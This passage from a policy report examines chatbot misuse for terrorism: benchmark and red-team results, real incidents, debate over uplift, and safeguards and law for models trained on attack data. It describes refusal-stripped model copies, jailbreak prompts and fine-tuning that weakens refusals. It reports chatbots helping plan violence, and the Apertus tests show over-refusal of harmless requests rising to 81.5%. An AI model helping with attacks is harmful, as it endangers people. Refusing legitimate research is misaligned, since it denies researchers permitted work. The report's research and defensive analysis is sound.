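Tech Against Terrorism wrote the prompts, paid for the tests and graded the answers. It also campaigns for developers to test their models for terrorist misuse and offers to help them do it. The grading could still be good, but deciding whether an answer gives "real help" takes judgement. Other experts could check the grading by scoring a sample without seeing the original scores. Cao and colleagues used two AI judges from different developers. For 98.7% of the answers from their adapter-trained models, the judges agreed on whether the model had complied. Judges would probably agree less often on how much an answer helped, which is harder to decide.

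A simple average across the 27 models doesn't show how likely an ordinary chatbot user is to get help, because it counts a little-used open model with 7 billion weights as much as a service with hundreds of millions of users. Only four of the 27 were closed, although closed services such as ChatGPT and Gemini are among the most popular chatbots.

Two of the 27 models were copies altered to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, these two could account for about 7 of the 32 percentage points, and without them the share of answers giving real help might fall to about 27%. That is still high, but it is a better estimate for models as developers release them.

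The rankings are uncertain too. Each model gave about 92 answers, so chance could move its score by around 10 percentage points. Claude and Falcon3 scored as the safest, with MiniMax close behind, but their order could easily change in a second run. Each model answered only three or four prompts for each kind of misuse.

Hadley calls every figure a lower bound, because a real user could ask again or approach the subject gradually. He is probably right that persistence would get more help, but the grading and the mix of models could have made the figures too high as well as too low. The pilot also left out what happens after a model answers. The provider of a closed model can notice suspicious use and block the account, but nobody can do that for a model running on a private computer.

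Others are working on tests with longer conversations. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark in which a simulated user talks to a chatbot, and AI and human judges score the whole conversation. The researchers will check the judges' scores against experts' scores, which would address one weakness of the Tech Against Terrorism pilot.

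### The "Killer Apps" tests

An earlier investigation, *Killer Apps*, had already tested chatbots through conversations. According to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys in December 2025 and asked ten chatbots for help with violent plans, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations.

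On average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of their responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. Claude accounts for most of the 12% average, since the other nine chatbots discouraged violence only about 5% of the time.

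Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that Claude refused to tell a researcher where to buy a knife in Dublin because the researcher had already asked about revenge, school stabbings and the layout of a particular school. The knife question could be harmless on its own, so a test that asked only that question would miss this kind of refusal. Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases overall.

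The same exchange also shows that the 75% figure doesn't measure uplift, because a shop's address is easy to find without a chatbot. The tests are strong evidence that many chatbots failed to respond to obvious warning signs, including the user's apparent age, but weaker evidence that the answers would have made an attack easier.

The results are also a year old. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features, and that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems. Tech Against Terrorism's later results suggest that the general problem remained in mid-2026. However, it used different prompts and mostly different models, so comparing the two sets of percentages can't show whether chatbots improved.

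### Real cases

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks incidents, and by July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which someone used AI as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or other mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

Three cases show the kinds of help people sought:

- **Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025.** A 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school. Finnish court records show that the attacker had used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. DW's article adds that ChatGPT helped with the attacker's manifesto.
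- **Las Vegas, January 2025.** A man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck. Investigators found that he had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives, as IBTimes UK reports.
- **Paris.** French investigators allege that a man used ChatGPT to research explosive devices and their effects while planning a jihadist attack, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*. This was a plot, and the claim about ChatGPT is still an allegation.

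The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) lists further cases from 2025, including a foiled plot in Singapore and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. *Incident 1490* in the AI Incident Database describes a teenager who allegedly asked ChatGPT about attack methods before trying to stab an officer.

Most of these people seem to have acted alone, but organised groups use chatbots too. DW's article describes Cambridge University research in which members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the chatbots had helped with planning, weapons and avoiding detection. This evidence is important because it comes from inside a group with fighters and equipment. But interviews alone can't establish how accurate the answers were, or whether the group could have done the same things without the chatbots.

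### Whether AI made a difference in these cases

The tracker shows that attackers use AI, but it doesn't show that any of the attacks depended on it. It counts a death as linked to AI if the attacker used an AI tool as an assistant, whether the tool supplied a crucial fact or helped polish a manifesto.

Some attackers will have used chatbots simply because chatbots are so common. In a Pew survey cited by IBTimes UK, 64% of American teenagers had used one and 28% did so every day. If teenage attackers used chatbots at the same rate, about two-thirds would have used one for something. The number of cases on the tracker would therefore rise as chatbots spread, even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Police also find more such cases when they routinely examine suspects' chat histories.

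Comparing the chat with the rest of the investigation would give better evidence. For example, a suspect's search history might show weeks of failed searches for information that a chatbot then provided. An attack that used that information would be strong evidence of uplift. If the suspect had already found the same information on a website, the chatbot probably added little.

Another GNET article discusses three early cases and concludes that none of the cases public at the time appeared to show AI providing abilities that were hard to get by other means. It also notes that at least two of the three may not have been terrorism. Many more cases have become public since, so this conclusion needs checking against them. The Boko Haram interviews would be a good place to start, because the members described several kinds of technical help.

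There is even less evidence that chatbots turn people into terrorists. GNET counted one confirmed case of a chatbot contributing to someone's radicalisation towards political violence. In that case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after he and a chatbot companion had discussed his plan to kill the Queen.

### The sceptical case and Hadley's reply

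Sceptics argued against alarm in CTC Sentinel in May 2026. According to Hadley's summary, they hold that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, that many feared uses are still hypothetical, and that terrorists prefer tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of reaching an audience, from newspapers to livestreaming, but much slower to adopt advanced weapons. In the 2000s, governments feared that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction or launch devastating cyberattacks, but many of the attacks that followed involved knives and vehicles. This history is the basis for the argument that a chatbot may save a group some time on research or translation but will not make the difficult parts of an attack easy.

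CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will strengthen existing trends, such as attacks by individuals, rather than create new forms of terrorism, and that it will also help counterterrorism agencies. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise a tendency in the field to assume that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully.

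Hadley, replying in the July issue, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and adaptable, an open-weight model without refusals should suit them very well. It runs on a private computer, needs no account and leaves no record with a provider.

He also thinks the search-engine objection focuses too much on a single decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, an AI might give someone who is radicalising alone small corrections, encouragement and a sense that somebody takes the plan seriously, and these could add up. He told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, but that AI changes how quickly and easily they can find it.

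His reply is strongest on secrecy, but it combines the advantages of different models as if one model had them all. He acknowledges that a model with 2.8 trillion weights is too large to run at home, and that altered models can perform worse than the originals. A model that is cheap and simple to run is therefore usually much less capable than the best ones, though this gap may shrink as small models improve.

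The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and new capability is also not clear-cut. Saving a group with experienced members a few days of reading probably changes little. But a beginner with no contacts might give up after those few days, so the same saving could decide whether an attack happens. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of ability has stopped more mass-casualty attacks than lack of motivation, and that AI is starting to narrow the gap.

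Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, takes a middle position in DW's article. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI alone will make them more successful or much more common. His view fits the published evidence best, which shows that terrorists increasingly use AI and that chatbots often answer harmful requests, but shows very little about how this affects attacks. The benchmark's comparison with web search is the main reason to be more concerned than the sceptics are. Independent grading of the benchmark's answers would do more to settle the dispute than a longer list of incidents.

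### What the evidence implies for models trained on attack data

The tools named in these cases are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all general chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism's announcement doesn't name all 11 tools on its tracker, so the unnamed ones could include a specialised model. But nothing in the published cases points to a model trained on the GTD or any other collection of attack records.

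The lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that such models are safe, because few people use them. ConflLlama's page showed 372 downloads in one month, and most of its users are presumably researchers, so there would probably be no known misuse even if the model were quite helpful to an attacker.

People sought explanations from AI models, advice on their own plans, help with writing and, in some cases, encouragement. All of these require a model that can hold a conversation and draw on broad knowledge. ConflLlama can do very little of this, and an encoder such as ConfliBERT can do none of it, so a free chatbot would be far more useful to an attacker than either.

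A specialised model that answers questions, by contrast, might combine detailed knowledge of past attacks with refusals weakened by fine-tuning. Its developer might not notice, because accuracy on the intended task could improve at the same time. The telecom results show that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. For such a model, the starting model and the format of the training examples may matter more than whether the examples mention terrorism.

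## Rules and safeguards for attack data and the models trained on it

If a project only needs attack labels, the best safeguard is to release an encoder, which returns scores and can't generate text. Licences offer less protection, because nobody can enforce them once a stranger has the model file. Laws on large AI models don't cover a training run as small as ConflLlama's.

### The GTD licence

START lets people use the GTD only for non-commercial research and analysis. Users can publish analyses and charts, but they need written permission to post the data itself. They also can't trade the data for money or other benefits. A company needs a separate agreement to build a product on the database.

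These rules probably have more to do with funding than security. When START released its data for 2018, it made CHC Global, a London firm that advises on and insures terrorism risks, its exclusive commercial distributor. HSToday reported that the aim was to keep the database going and free for academics. Anyone who accepted non-commercial terms could still search the records online.

START's licence has no clause on AI training, so it is unclear whether publishing a trained model counts as posting the data. A classifier is arguably a product of analysis, like a table of regression results, which START allows people to publish. But if users could get a model to reproduce GTD summaries, publishing the model would have much the same effect as posting them.

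Courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that an image generator was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it didn't store them. A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court ruled that models able to reproduce song lyrics did contain copies of them. Neither ruling governs START's licence, which falls under US copyright law and the law of Maryland. Still, they suggest that it matters how much text people can recover from a model. One pass of training probably left only fragments of the summaries in ConflLlama, so the argument for treating the model as analysis is fairly strong. START could settle the question, but it now lists its whole GTD team as "alumni", so it isn't clear who would answer.

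The non-commercial condition may also not apply to everyone who uses a model trained on the GTD. START's licence binds people who access the database, and a company that downloads the model from Hugging Face may never have done so. Developers can reduce this problem by repeating START's conditions in the model's licence.

Sharing the training data is a more direct risk. Meher writes that the model, code and data for Confli-mBERT are public on Hugging Face. If the data include GTD summaries, posting them required written permission, which he may well have. A researcher without permission could instead publish the code and a list of event IDs, so others can rebuild the dataset from their own copy of the GTD.

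### ACLED's limits on AI training

ACLED, the conflict database that researchers used to train AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, has explicit rules on AI. Its *End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) prohibits using the data to train or test a model in a way that creates a substitute for ACLED's products, lets others extract the data, or exceeds the user's licence. Developers must also credit ACLED and use technical and contractual controls to prevent extraction. ACLED's *Content Usage Terms* (2025) apply the same limits to academic and experimental work.

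A classifier that returns only labels should easily satisfy the rule on extraction. This is harder for an open-weight model that writes text, because its developer can't control what users do with it and would need to show before release that there is little to extract.

ACLED also forbids using its data to develop competing datasets with similar content or structure. This may be the bigger obstacle, because people usually train a model on ACLED's labels so that it can code new events as ACLED does. Using such a model to study errors in event coding would probably be allowed, but using it to publish a weekly list of attacks in Nigeria might not be. ACLED reserves the right to decide who has complied, so it makes sense to ask before starting a project like the second one.

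ACLED's deletion rules are also hard to follow once a model has been published. When a licence ends, the user must delete the data and, unless ACLED agrees otherwise, withdraw and delete anything made with it. ACLED can end a licence if the user stops using its data for three months, which could easily happen after a paper comes out. Taking down a model's page doesn't delete the copies others have downloaded. Anyone who plans to release weights should get ACLED's written agreement that the model can stay available.

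### Llama's terms and ConflLlama's model card

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 bans using the model to plan or promote terrorism or for military purposes. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which covers a later version, makes following the policy a condition of use. Researchers and government agencies whose intended use is prohibited or unclear can write to the company for clarification, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. On ConflLlama's model card, Meher and Brandt ask people to use the model for research only.

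Neither Meta nor Meher and Brandt can enforce these terms once somebody has the weights, because they can't see how people use a model on a private computer. Meta asks people to report violations by email, but that only works if somebody notices one. If Meta withdrew a user's permission, the downloaded copy would keep working. A person preparing an attack already risks prison, so a possible lawsuit over a licence is unlikely to deter them.

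Meta's ban on military use, for example, didn't stop researchers linked to China's army from building ChatBIT on a Llama model.

Developers usually train their models to follow their acceptable use policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how many of them make prohibited output less likely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to guide the training. Meta listed terrorism among the risks to address in this training for Llama 2. ConflLlama probably started from a base model without this training, so its only safeguard would be the written policy.

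The terms still have some value because universities and companies usually follow them. The terms may also give a hosting site grounds to remove a harmful copy.

### Why an encoder is the safer release

An encoder returns only labels, which are more accurate than ConflLlama's, and its training does less to make it memorise the records. It has to predict only the labels, and a complete set contains about 2 bits of information per event, based on the GTD's label counts. ConflLlama almost certainly learned to predict the whole passage, which contains roughly 280 bits that were new to Llama. An encoder could still memorise some wording if that helped it predict the labels, but its training doesn't reward reproducing a summary.

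The limit on output applies to the finished classifier but not to every encoder. One of the base models, eventdata-utd's *ConfliBERT-scr-uncased*, fills in missing words and doesn't classify anything until someone fine-tunes it. A skilled user might be able to turn a GTD classifier back into this kind of model, but it would only guess missing words in sentences the user had already written. That would be a very poor way to get information from the GTD, which is already public.

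Projects with good reasons to use a generative model, such as to explain its labels, can still count errors only on the label line during training. ConflLlama doesn't need to write summaries to classify attacks, so this would make it much less likely to memorise the summaries while reducing accuracy little or not at all.

### Gated downloads and tests before release

A gated download requires people to accept terms, and sometimes to get approval, before they can download a model's weights. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL use one for Apertus, a family of open models they develop with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that the gate records each user's agreement to the policy and lets the team send updates to people who have deployed a model. The updates may be more useful than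 the record, since they let a developer warn users about a fault found after release.

Requiring approval to download a model doesn't stop people from lying about their purpose, and anyone approved can pass the file on. It would add little protection for ConflLlama, because an attacker who was turned away could search the GTD's website. It would help more with a model trained on confidential reports, but even then the developer would have better control by keeping the weights private and running the model for approved users.

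Testing a model before release is more useful than asking about users' intentions afterwards. For ConflLlama, the main test compares how often the model reproduces summaries used in training with how often it reproduces ones left out. The test needs a large sample. If a model reproduces none of 500 training summaries, it could still reproduce up to about 0.6% of the full training set (3 divided by 500, at 95% confidence), or 48 of 8,000 events. The test is automatic, so a developer could run it on all 8,000.

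Developers should also check whether the attack summaries a model invents name real people. START forbids using the GTD to draw conclusions about a person's criminal record or legal status. An invented summary could falsely accuse a real person, which may be a more realistic harm than help with an attack. Developers could estimate how often this happens by generating a few thousand summaries and searching them for names.

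A model that answers questions also needs a test that compares its answers to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. An open-weight model can't pass on refusals alone, because people can remove them.

### How Apertus limits what a model learns

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of the Apertus models is their limited capability, rather than their trained refusals. Some of the limits come from the training data. The team uses only public datasets, filters out toxic text and personal information, and leaves out pages from websites whose owners have asked not to be crawled, even if the pages were collected before the request. It also excludes material with non-commercial or research-only licences, which should rule out the GTD file, though news reports about the same attacks could still be included.

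The team also makes it harder for the models to memorise text word for word. Apertus uses the Goldfish loss, which leaves a random selection of tokens out of the error that training tries to reduce:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_i g_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to token *x<sub>i</sub>* after reading the tokens before it, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is 0 for a token left out and 1 for the others. The same tokens must be left out each time a passage repeats, or the model would learn them on another pass.

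Suppose a summary has 70 tokens and the training loss always skips the same seven. The model can memorise the other 63 but has to predict those seven from context. If it predicts each correctly half the time, it reproduces the full summary about once in 128 attempts.

This would be a sensible addition to any fine-tuning that includes the descriptions from attack records. It is less effective at keeping facts out of a model, because if 50 articles describe the same attack in different words, the model can learn what happened without memorising any of them.

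There is little sign that these measures reduced dangerous knowledge. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 56.7%, and a Llama 3.3 model of the same size, 70 billion weights, scored 57.1%. Both Apertus 1.5 models scored about two points higher than their predecessors. The team didn't try to lower the scores, because the test overlaps with general knowledge. The "capability limitations" therefore seem to reflect the models' general ability more than any targeted removal of knowledge.

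### The October 2026 dual-use tests

The team reported more direct evidence from manual tests in October 2026. Testers tried both the normal models and copies with the refusals removed, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The team also gave early access to outside evaluators, including Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

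The altered copies wrote realistic-looking instructions for some weapons, but the testers judged that none of the instructions they examined was sufficient on its own or went beyond what was available on the web. Neither version gave useful military or insurgent knowledge in the cases they analysed.

Testing the altered copies was the right choice, because an attacker could make one too. A model that does no harm even without refusals is much safer to publish than one that depends on them. But the published results have gaps. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of cases, and they keep the grading criteria private because these could help attackers. They didn't test for help with making biological or nuclear weapons, which they considered beyond a home attacker. The testers also judged only the written answers, which can't show whether people would get further with the model than without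 it.

Fine-tuning can add knowledge that a model didn't have when it was tested with its refusals removed. A clean result for the original Apertus therefore doesn't carry over to a version trained on detailed technical documents about attacks, and that version's developer would have to repeat the tests.

The tests also suggest that stronger refusals lead a model to reject more harmless requests. On a set of requests designed to sound harmful but be harmless, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% after the later stages of training. Some of those requests did deserve a refusal, so the rise matters more than the final figure. Terrorism researchers would often have legitimate questions refused, because an honest question about an attack can look much like a dangerous one. The model still complied with 31.5% of harmful requests that people had written to get around its refusals,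 compared with 1.3% of direct ones.

### Compute thresholds in the EU and the United States

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Somebody who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for this at one third of the computing used to train the original model, or one third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations if that amount is unknown.

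A common estimate of the operations needed for training, *C*, multiplies the number of weights, *N*, by the number of training tokens, *D*, and by six:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For Llama 3 8B, which has 8.03 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. ConflLlama was trained on about 8,000 passages of at most 1,024 tokens each, or up to about 8.2 million tokens in total. Most passages were far shorter, so the estimate in the table is probably about ten times too high.

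| | Operations |
|---|---|
| ConflLlama's fine-tuning, high estimate | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| The most one A100 could perform in 3,500 seconds | 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| EU threshold if the original amount is unknown | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| One third of Llama 3 8B's training | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Californian threshold for a frontier model | 10<sup>26</sup> |

Training ConflLlama took about 1/600,000 of the compute that would meet the threshold for modifying Llama. The A100 that Meher and Brandt used would have to run at full speed for 24 years to reach that threshold. A police force that used the model would have to check a separate part of the Act, where the duties depend on what a system does.

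US state laws on frontier AI don't cover ConflLlama either. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the original training of Llama 3 8B, ConflLlama's base model, used about 1/140 of that. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is also for the largest developers.

These thresholds make sense for dangers that grow with a model's general ability, but they are poorly suited to judging the danger of particular training data. Fine-tuning Llama on confidential technical documents about attacks could take as little computing as fine-tuning it on GTD summaries. In both cases, these laws let the developer decide whether to release the model.

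### The UK offence of holding information useful to terrorists

British criminal law is more relevant because it concerns the information itself. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information, or view it online, if it is "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose.

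The courts have narrowed the offence to information that offers practical help and is of a kind that calls for an explanation. A train timetable doesn't qualify, even though a terrorist might use one. GTD summaries would probably fall outside the offence too, because they report what happened and contain little about method.

A person with a reasonable excuse commits no offence, and since 2019 the Act has named academic research and journalism as examples. Once a defendant has produced evidence of such an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. These rules should protect a university researcher, even one who studies quite detailed material. A hobbyist who collected attack manuals to train a chatbot would have a much weaker defence, although excuses the Act doesn't name can also count.

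It is less clear how section 58 applies to a trained model. The Act covers electronic records, but a model might write information useful for terrorism that nobody could find by inspecting its weights. Publishing carries a separate risk because, under the Terrorism Act 2006, distributing material useful for terrorism can be an offence if the person intends to assist terrorists or is reckless about doing so. A developer's research excuse for holding detailed documents may not also cover releasing a model trained on them.

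### What restrictions cost

Restricting access makes research harder to check. If a developer withdrew an open model after publication, researchers without a copy could no longer repeat the studies that used it. The same problem arises when a company retires a commercial model.

Restricting access would hurt poorer institutions the most. Confli-mBERT is a 700 MB file that runs on an ordinary laptop, so a small university can use it without paying for each request. Requiring a university email address or a signed institutional agreement could exclude journalists and local organisations in the countries with the most attacks. The project would also need staff to handle applications, and it may have none once its grant ends.

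Local models also have a privacy advantage. Event descriptions can contain sensitive details about victims and suspects, and Meher warns that sending them to a foreign company may conflict with university rules, European data protection law or agreements with data providers. The benefit is small for GTD summaries, which are already public, but much larger for witness interviews or unpublished field reports. The same privacy would protect an attacker using an open model, though this trade-off becomes serious only when the model can help with an attack.

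For models trained on the GTD, these costs outweigh the small reduction in risk from restricting downloads. Stronger measures make sense as a model's answers and training documents become more useful to an attacker:

| Model | Safeguards that fit the risk |
|---|---|
| Encoder that labels attacks | Open download, with the data provider's conditions repeated in the licence |
| Generative model trained on GTD summaries | Training on the labels only, checks for copied text and names, then open download |
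| Model that answers questions about attacks | Examples of refusals in the training data, and tests for harmful answers before and after fine-tuning |
| Model trained on confidential or technical documents | Tests on a copy without refusals, legal advice, and access for approved users without releasing the weights |
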